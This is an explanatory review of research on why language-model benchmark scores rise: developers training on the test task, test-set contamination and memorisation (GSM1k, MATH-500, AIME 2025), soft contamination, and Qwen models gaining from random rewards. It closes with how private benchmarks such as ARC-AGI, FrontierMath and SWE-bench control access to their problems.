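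Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because developers' technical reports began around then to describe training choices aimed at tests. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instructions and answers in the main training data. Stability AI rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mixture of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all such practices training on the test task, and none of them requires a developer to use any test items.

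The exact cut-off month matters little. With a cut-off of September 2023, the gaps are 7.4 points on MMLU and 15.8 on GSM8K, and with January 2024 they are 5.6 and 14.6. Models trained on both English and Chinese text also beat those trained mainly on English, by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. The splits by date and by language overlap considerably, but the language gap on MMLU is larger than the gap between newer and older models, so the date is probably only a rough marker for how a developer trained its models.

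### The same practice for every model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by giving every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The models went through the material three times.

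The gap between newer and older models fell to about half a point on both benchmarks, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because older models gained much more from the practice. Some that had scored no better than guessing improved by more than ten points. Settings that favoured older models could have produced the same result, so the researchers repeated the MMLU test using the best of five learning rates for each newer model. This only changed a half-point lead for the older models into a half-point lead for the newer ones.

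The result is more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. In the paper's second regression, which lets the effect of compute vary more freely, the remaining gap is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). Because the standard error on GSM8K is so large, the data are still consistent with a real advantage of about 6 points for newer models, a third of the original gap.

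The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, using the models that had already received practice training. The benchmarks included GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; MuSR, which has long stories that require several steps of reasoning; and BBH, which has difficult tasks from BIG-bench.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | Size of gap after practice (points) |
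|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On MMLU Pro and MATH the remaining gap is statistically significant. One possible reason is that the practice material didn't match these tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. For MATH they suggest a difference in problem formatting, but they didn't test this, and newer models may really be better at hard mathematics.

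Hugging Face, which runs a public leaderboard for open models, chose GPQA and MuSR partly because it thought their items were unlikely to have leaked. Newer models still scored higher than older ones on both, but the difference disappeared after general practice with multiple-choice questions.

### Recreating the gap

Equal scores after practice could also arise if better data had given newer models skills that older models then learned from the fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore checked whether practice alone could produce a gap as large as the one observed.

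They took only the older models, kept an unchanged copy of each, and fine-tuned another copy of the larger ones on the practice material, this time for one pass. The fine-tuned copies led the unchanged ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. They then fine-tuned both groups on practice material, which reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

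They also trained a classifier to predict from a model's compute and score whether it was new or old. For GSM8K it was right 74 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 52.5 per cent, about chance, when the older models had been further trained on 64,000 practice examples. Such training is therefore enough to produce the jump. These experiments can't establish how much of it each newer model had, and they assume that practice examples have much the same effect after the main training as during it.

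Changing the format of the questions gives more direct evidence. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a short text, normally use cloze scoring. The model sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on either test. The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, listing the four options and asking the model to pick one. In this format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. After the researchers trained every model on the multiple-choice material, the gaps were 1.4 and 0.9 points, neither significant.

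The reverse change, switching MMLU to cloze scoring, cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. If those models had learned more about law or history from the same compute, some of their lead should have remained.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that memorised test items probably don't explain the gains on MMLU. The MMLU result alone would be weak evidence, because a model that had memorised "question 12, answer B" would also do better only when the options had letters. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the ARC and HellaSwag results, since the gap appeared when the researchers put the questions into a form that those tests don't normally use.

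None of this applies directly to GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice. Its scores jumped more than twice as much as MMLU's, and all the evidence that practice caused the jump comes from fine-tuning.

### The point of emergence moves to smaller models

The same data are relevant to the older dispute about emergent abilities, in which MMLU was the strongest evidence for a real threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found a sharp rise on MMLU when they used the Brier score. They then fine-tuned the older models in steps and refitted the point of emergence after each one.

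| Practice examples | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOPs) | Variation that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice, models began to beat guessing at about the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, roughly a twentieth as much. The last column shows how well a straight line, with no flat stretch, fits accuracy against the logarithm of compute. By the end of practice, the fit was almost perfect.

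GSM8K changed in the same direction but more slowly. Its point of emergence fell from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs after 320,000 examples, and the share of variation that a straight line explains rose from 52 to 86 per cent.

The metric stayed the same throughout, so this explanation differs from Schaeffer and colleagues'. Many small models apparently had knowledge that MMLU tests but couldn't pick an option from a list. The clusters among the retrained Qwen2.5 copies probably had a similar cause. Fine-tuning small models on a task can therefore give early warning of an ability that they would otherwise seem to lack. Cloze scoring also makes the curves smoother, but it works only where there are options to compare.

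### Whether practice counts as progress

A fair objection is that training is supposed to teach models to do tasks. A base model that can answer multiple-choice questions or solve word problems on release is more useful than one that can't, and a school shouldn't stop teaching arithmetic because it is on the exam.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task malpractice; they regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, the researchers want anyone comparing models to give every model the same practice on the test task first.

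The researchers object to the conclusions people draw from comparing unequally prepared models. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 scored far higher than Llama 2 at equal compute, while every Pythia model scored at about chance. After practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve. Practice also changed a model's rank on MMLU by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. To measure progress since November 2023, the researchers plotted the best score at each level of compute, with and without models released after that date, and took the area between the two curves. Equal practice cut this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K.

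The objection is weaker for MMLU, because people use it to measure what a model knows, and skill with lettered options has little to do with knowledge of law or medicine. GSM8K is meant to measure whether a model can solve word problems, and 600,000 practice problems may well teach it to solve them. If so, the older models caught up by learning to solve word problems, and the newer models' higher scores reflected a real ability to solve them.

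The source of the gain still matters for forecasting, because extra practice adds little once models have had enough of it. A line drawn through scores from before and after late 2023 would therefore exaggerate the later rate of improvement. The regression also doesn't show that newer models can be much cheaper to run for similar performance. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion at about the same training compute.

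### New problems in the style of GSM8K

If developers had trained their models on GSM8K's test problems, the models should do worse on new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by having people write a new test, GSM1k. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

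Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce a new one that took a specified number of steps, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Writers could not use language models. Other workers then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. This check left 1,419 of the 2,108 problems, and a further audit left 1,375. Because models do worse with bigger numbers, the team then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205. The work cost about $180,000, and the team kept the problems private, promising to publish them by June 2025.

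Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets in several ways. Given four GSM8K problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also showed little difference between the sets. But one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1 per cent of either set, which is too few to reveal a difference in difficulty.

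The final version of the paper reports drops of up to 8 percentage points. These are some of its results:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
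| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models lost accuracy less consistently. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing.

The pattern across model families is more reliable than any single row, because each change in score has a random error of one to two points and depends heavily on the prompt. With different worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2, Phi-3 Medium gained half a point, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lost 6.4 points instead of gaining 3.1.

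Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models kept their scores. The models' developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. They prefer the second explanation because Mistral is unlikely to have taken special care with its largest model alone, which they describe as the only one in its family without a loss. In their own table, however, one of the small Mistral models lost only 0.9 points, the same as GPT-3.5, which weakens this argument. Filtering also has limits at the largest companies. OpenAI's 2026 audit of the programming test SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the test's problems in training.

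### How much of the rise survives on new problems

Zhang and colleagues measured score drops in individual models, but their results can also be used to test the jump of late 2023. Llama 2 13B (July 2023) and Google's Gemma 7B (February 2024) used broadly similar training compute, about 1.6 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. Gemma led by 28.3 points on GSM8K and by 23.0 on the new problems in GSM1k, so it kept about four-fifths of its lead. The lead shrank by 5.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6, and by 3.1 points with the alternative prompt. Gemma 2B also led Llama 2 7B, by 4.4 points on GSM8K and 5.4 on GSM1k, with less than half the compute.

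Two pairs are a small sample, but the largest drop in the study is also much smaller than the 19-point jump. Leaked or memorised problems may have added a few points to the newer models' scores, but most of the gain carried over to problems the models couldn't have seen.

To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to drop more in accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was 0.36, which accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in ranks.

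The exceptions suggest that scores can be inflated in other ways. Math-Shepherd lost 7.2 points even though it gave the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the right reasoning from those grades without seeing the problems themselves. The Llemma models lost almost nothing, even though their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers may also have inflated scores by collecting problems similar to GSM8K's or by saving the version of a model that scored best on it.

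### Gains that pass a test on new items

A model that has trained on problems similar to GSM8K's should do well on GSM1k too, because GSM1k was designed to resemble GSM8K. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how much such training raises scores on unseen items. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model what it needs to solve that item. For instance, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contained a function that does the same thing with quite different code.

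They searched about 260 gigabytes of that data and found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76 per cent of the problems they checked from the programming contest site Codeforces. Olmo's developers had filtered their data in the usual way, by removing text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark. No single published filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11 per cent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6 per cent of the MBPP duplicates.

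Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by splitting three benchmarks in half, training Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of one half, and testing it on both halves.

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the test items raised accuracy by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half. Exact and reworded copies raised it equally. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the duplicated half and 2 on the other, while reworded copies added 9 and 7. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies added 11.5 and 6.5. Training on texts that resembled the test items but weren't duplicates barely changed the scores.

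These doses were much higher than a model would normally receive. The researchers estimate that about 4 in 10,000 examples in ordinary training data are semantic duplicates. At that rate, training on reworded MuSR items still raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two generations of Qwen models. An earlier draft gave higher figures for realistic doses. The result is partly artificial, since the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions the models trained on, so some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

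Spiesberger and colleagues call these gains shallow because they mostly didn't extend to related benchmarks, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the gains. They compared MuSR with a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent, barely above guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. They compared ZebraLogic with ARC's science questions, which test something else. MBPP and HumanEval were the most similar pair, since both involve writing short Python functions, and the gain did carry over between them. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), the earlier draft, reports a "surprising jump" on HumanEval after training on reworded MBPP problems, and suggests that the variety of the rewordings forced the model to generalise.

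The results on unseen items still limit what GSM1k can establish. On MuSR, the whole gain came from training on versions of the benchmark's own items, yet a comparison of old and new items would have shown no drop in scores. So the newer models' scores on GSM1k rule out memorised answers as the main cause of their rise, but they are also what one would expect if developers had trained the models on many problems of the same kind.

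### A test on AIME 2025

Researchers can also look for leaks without writing new problems, by comparing models released before and after a test became public. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this for AIME 2025, that year's edition of an American mathematics competition for school students. Its problems became available on 6 February 2025. The comparison covers 90 models, 28 from before that date and 62 from after it, and uses their scores on an older test, MATH-500, to allow for general mathematical skill:

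$$\operatorname{logit}(y) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(m) + \gamma P + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is a model's share of correct answers on AIME 2025 and $m$ is its share on MATH-500. The logit of a share $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. $P$ is 1 for models released on or after 6 February. If later models were trained on the AIME problems, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make $\gamma$ positive.

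The estimate of $\gamma$ is positive, at 0.58, but not statistically significant. To calculate the p-value, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the before-and-after labels among models with similar MATH-500 scores. About 15 per cent of the shuffles gave a shift at least as large (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude there is no clear evidence that leaks inflated the scores.

That conclusion is cautious and isn't evidence that no leak occurred. A shift of 0.58 is large if real, enough to raise a model's score from 50 to 64 per cent. The standard error is 0.33, and an ordinary one-sided t-test on the same numbers would give a p-value of about 0.04. The shift could also have causes other than leaks. After February 2025, many developers released models that write out long chains of reasoning, which may help more with AIME's hard problems than with MATH-500. Leaks in the older test could bias the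 estimate in either direction, for instance if Qwen models that had memorised MATH-500 problems were more common in one group than the other.

The test also can't detect training on the test task. AIME problems from earlier years have long been public, and developers could train on them as easily before February 2025 as after. Such training would raise both groups' AIME scores and leave $\gamma$ at zero.

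## The gain from random rewards in Qwen models

MATH-500, the older test in the AIME comparison, consists of 500 competition problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B extra training that rewarded answers at random. Surprisingly, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the training rewarded correct answers. The gain mostly disappeared when researchers tried other developers' models or new problems, though later work found it again in a few unexpected cases.

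### Training on a coin toss

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a way of training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely. The algorithm in this case, GRPO, compares each reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

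$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes answer $i$ more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If 4 of 16 answers earn a reward, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each of those four and −0.58 for each of the other twelve.

When a coin toss decides the rewards, $A_i$ averages zero for every answer, right or wrong. Even if most of the model's answers are right, that would not explain why random rewards work. Most of the rewarded answers would be right, but so would most of the penalised ones, and the two effects should cancel out.

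Shao and colleagues compared several kinds of reward over 300 training steps, using problems separate from the test. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| One example | Solving a single training problem correctly | 26.0 |
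| Incorrect answer | Matching a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 all eventually produced similar gains, of roughly 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero had no effect, because the algorithm then did not favor any answer over another.

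### The same training on Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four of Meta's Llama 3 models and two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Both OLMo models improved significantly only when they were rewarded for correct answers.

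A low starting score doesn't fully explain these failures. OLMo 2 7B began at 9.0 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began at 36.8, almost the same as the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at 36.2. The Qwen model began to improve with random rewards after more than 100 steps.

Another laboratory found the same contrast. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little benefit or some harm in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The original measurement was therefore repeatable, but the jump didn't carry over to a model from another company.

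This matters for other research because many groups had tested new training methods only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on models from other families.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues' explanation starts from an odd habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In 65 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code. It wrote out the supposed result itself. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, while answers in words alone were right 28 per cent of the time. (A table in the paper gives 35 per cent for the answers in words, but only 28 fits the overall score.)

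Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. At step 150, when accuracy had reached 65.0 per cent, most of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from words to code. The published percentages imply that there were 142 such problems and that the number it solved among them rose from 34 to 98, a gain of 64 out of a total gain of 78. It did slightly worse than before on problems where it had already used code. On the 33 problems where it used words both times, it improved from 15 to 31 correct, so the switch to code can't explain the whole gain.

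A simple prompt gives more direct evidence. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. It also lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which was less accurate with code than without it. The two Qwen2.5-Math models, which already used code well, gained the most, but the small general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had never written code before, also rose from 3.0 to 13.0 per cent.

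It is harder to explain why random rewards would encourage code. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can change the probability of a token. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards on average push the probability up when it is below that range and down when it is above it. For a token that starts at 0.85, the top of the range is 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so only the upward push applies. Clipping would therefore reinforce what the model already does most often.

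The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gain without clipping, though some unclipped runs did well by chance. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They report that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens and calculate that its effect was too small to guide training. Still, the February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper emphasises clipping more than the original did.

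### Completing truncated problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 problems. To check, they gave the model only the first part of each problem and had it generate the rest. They counted how often it reproduced the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full problem.

Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time. Given only the first 40 per cent, it still managed 39.2 per cent. These are the results for the 60 per cent version on six benchmarks:

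| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduces the rest | Llama 3.1 8B reproduces the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen could not have guessed the exact wording of half the problems in a test, so it must have seen many of them. The zeros on the two 2025 benchmarks fit this conclusion. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because that version of Llama solved only 1.6 per cent of the complete problems. The instruction-trained version, which is a fairer comparison, solved 43.6 per cent of the complete problems and 15.0 per cent of the truncated ones.

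The test shows that Qwen remembers problems, but not that remembered answers caused the gain from random rewards. Results on Minerva Math are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Qwen could complete almost none of the Minerva Math problems, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that scores changed most on Minerva Math and MATH-500 after training with spurious rewards.

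### Newly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues also wanted problems that no model could have seen before. Their program, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It repeatedly joins two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, chosen at random, for up to 20 steps. They generated 1,000 problems of each length. For the 5-step and 10-step versions, they trained the models on 700 problems and tested them on the other 300.

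The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 40.3 scores about 0.85 when the correct value is 40.

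With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and its typical result eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for matching common wrong answers gave at most small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that better answers received lower rewards, performance quickly collapsed.

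Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematical strength can't be the cause of the MATH-500 gain, since a strong model should have improved on clean problems too. But they changed the training problems and the reward formula as well as the test items, and long decimal calculations may offer little scope for the code habit that helps on MATH-500. A stricter test would give new problems to the model already trained with random rewards.

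Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The two tests are a good comparison because they come from the same competition, but each has only 30 problems, so the difference could be chance.

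### The low starting score

Much of the jump may come from how the researchers measured the model before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that hadn't been trained on conversations, but the usual test wraps each problem in a chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation. Wu and colleagues found that the model scored 50.6 per cent with the template and 72.2 per cent without it. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points to 70.8 per cent, about what the model could already reach without a template.

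An irrelevant prompt can have a similar effect. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, one such prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more broadly that several papers on reinforcement learning measured their gains from baselines that were too low.

Two simple controls give similar estimates of what the correct rewards themselves added. Training with correct rewards raised the model's score to 78.5 per cent, which is 6.3 points above its score without a template and 7.7 points above its score after random rewards. Both differences are about a quarter of the original 29.1-point gain, though the first is rough because it combines results from two laboratories. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and other uninformative rewards as a standard control,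 alongside tests on several model families.

The results with the better prompt don't show whether the model was reasoning or remembering. When the problems were cut to 60 per cent of their length, the model answered 53.6 per cent of them without the template but only 20.2 per cent with it. The template may have blocked the model's memory of the problems, or it may have made the model treat an unfinished sentence as a complete question.

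### Gains in other families

Chen and colleagues reported that random rewards also improved a model outside the Qwen family. They trained a Llama model that had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it made a similar gain. QwQ-32B also improved, but it comes from the Qwen team and so adds little independent evidence. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had no comparable gain.

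They conclude that strong models benefit and weak ones don't, whether or not the test has leaked. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so their main example doesn't rule out memorization.

Their mathematical account has a gap as well. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct answers an average of

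$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

compared with accurate rewards. With 16 answers, this loss falls from 4 when 8 are correct to 1.75 when 14 are. However, the same expression gives the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have provided. After the loss, the average push towards correct answers is zero for strong and weak models alike. The formula helps explain why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

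The best evidence outside Qwen is in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, so they changed both the model family and the items. The checkpoint from the end of OLMo's main training solved 2.5 per cent of the problems, and random rewards added 4.3 points on average. After main training, OLMo's developers switched to a smaller, more task-focused mixture of data. A checkpoint from shortly after the switch solved 13.5 per cent, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

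The eight runs behind that average had two very different outcomes. Four ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, so the other four must have averaged less than 20. The result also depended on the checkpoint. Across twelve checkpoints from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. A researcher with one run could easily have seen a large jump or none at all. Shao and colleagues' flat results for OLMo therefore don't prove that random rewards never work on that family.

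Mao and colleagues even replaced the questions with random tokens while keeping the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, the model's score on real problems still rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no recorded score exceeded 23 per cent. The best of 32 runs isn't typical, but its gain can't have come from recalling answers to training questions, since there were none. The instruction apparently brought out a way of working that the model already had. Mao and colleagues accept that this may be only a more reliable way of producing answers.

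### Separating memory from habit

These results weaken the claim that random rewards can only work through leaked answers. They don't show how much memory contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500, where the evidence of a leak is strong. Yan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model and found that, after training with incorrect rewards, Qwen gave higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the change in Qwen to particular middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting neurons there.

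In these experiments, Yan and colleagues treated every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This is a weakness, because the group would also include any problem that the model solved by switching from words to code. On LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of a leak, the small gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute these gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

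Memorization of benchmark problems and Qwen's habit of writing code could both contribute to the gain, and they may have the same source. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen truncated problems, some of its continuations included Python code, so its training data may have contained benchmark problems with solutions in code. Two changes to the test would help distinguish the explanations.

| Test before and after random-reward training | If recalled answers cause the gain | If the code habit causes the gain |
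|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 problems with new numbers and new answers | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| Original MATH-500 problems, with code prevented | The gain remains | The gain disappears |

Shao and colleagues have run parts of this experiment. They report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalled answers can't explain. When they retold the problems as different stories, the model stopped using code. They also combined some rewards with a ban on Python. The gain from the format reward disappeared, as the code explanation predicts. The gain from rewarding incorrect answers survived in full on MATH-500 but shrank on AMC and AIME, so something other than code also raised accuracy on MATH-500, the benchmark Qwen has memorized best.

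*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, still considers the cause an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. To compare the explanations fairly, researchers would need to run both tests on the same trained models with many random seeds, and measure each gain against the untrained model's score with its best prompt.

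## Records on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and SWE-bench, and problems kept from developers

Qwen could complete MATH-500 problems from memory because the problems are public. The owners of several newer benchmarks therefore keep some or all of their problems private. This makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out, because outsiders who test a closed model usually have to send the problems to its developer's computers.

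### Who can see a private problem

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Anyone can download the public puzzles and train a model on them.

ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. Developers' servers receive the puzzles during a test, so ARC Prize makes the developers agree not to keep the data, and it doesn't let the models search the web. It still expects some leakage over time and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. ARC Prize ranks entries in its own competition using a fully private set, which only a few trusted people can see. ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, has 120 puzzles in each set, according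 to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI, whose models are tested on it, paid for it and owns part of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has access to all of the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material, and a reader quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing.

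The third benchmark, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model must change the project's code to pass tests it can't see. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, and the original repairs are public. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 problems. Some come from open-source projects with licences that may discourage AI companies from training on the code. Others come from private code that Scale AI, where the researchers work, bought from startups.

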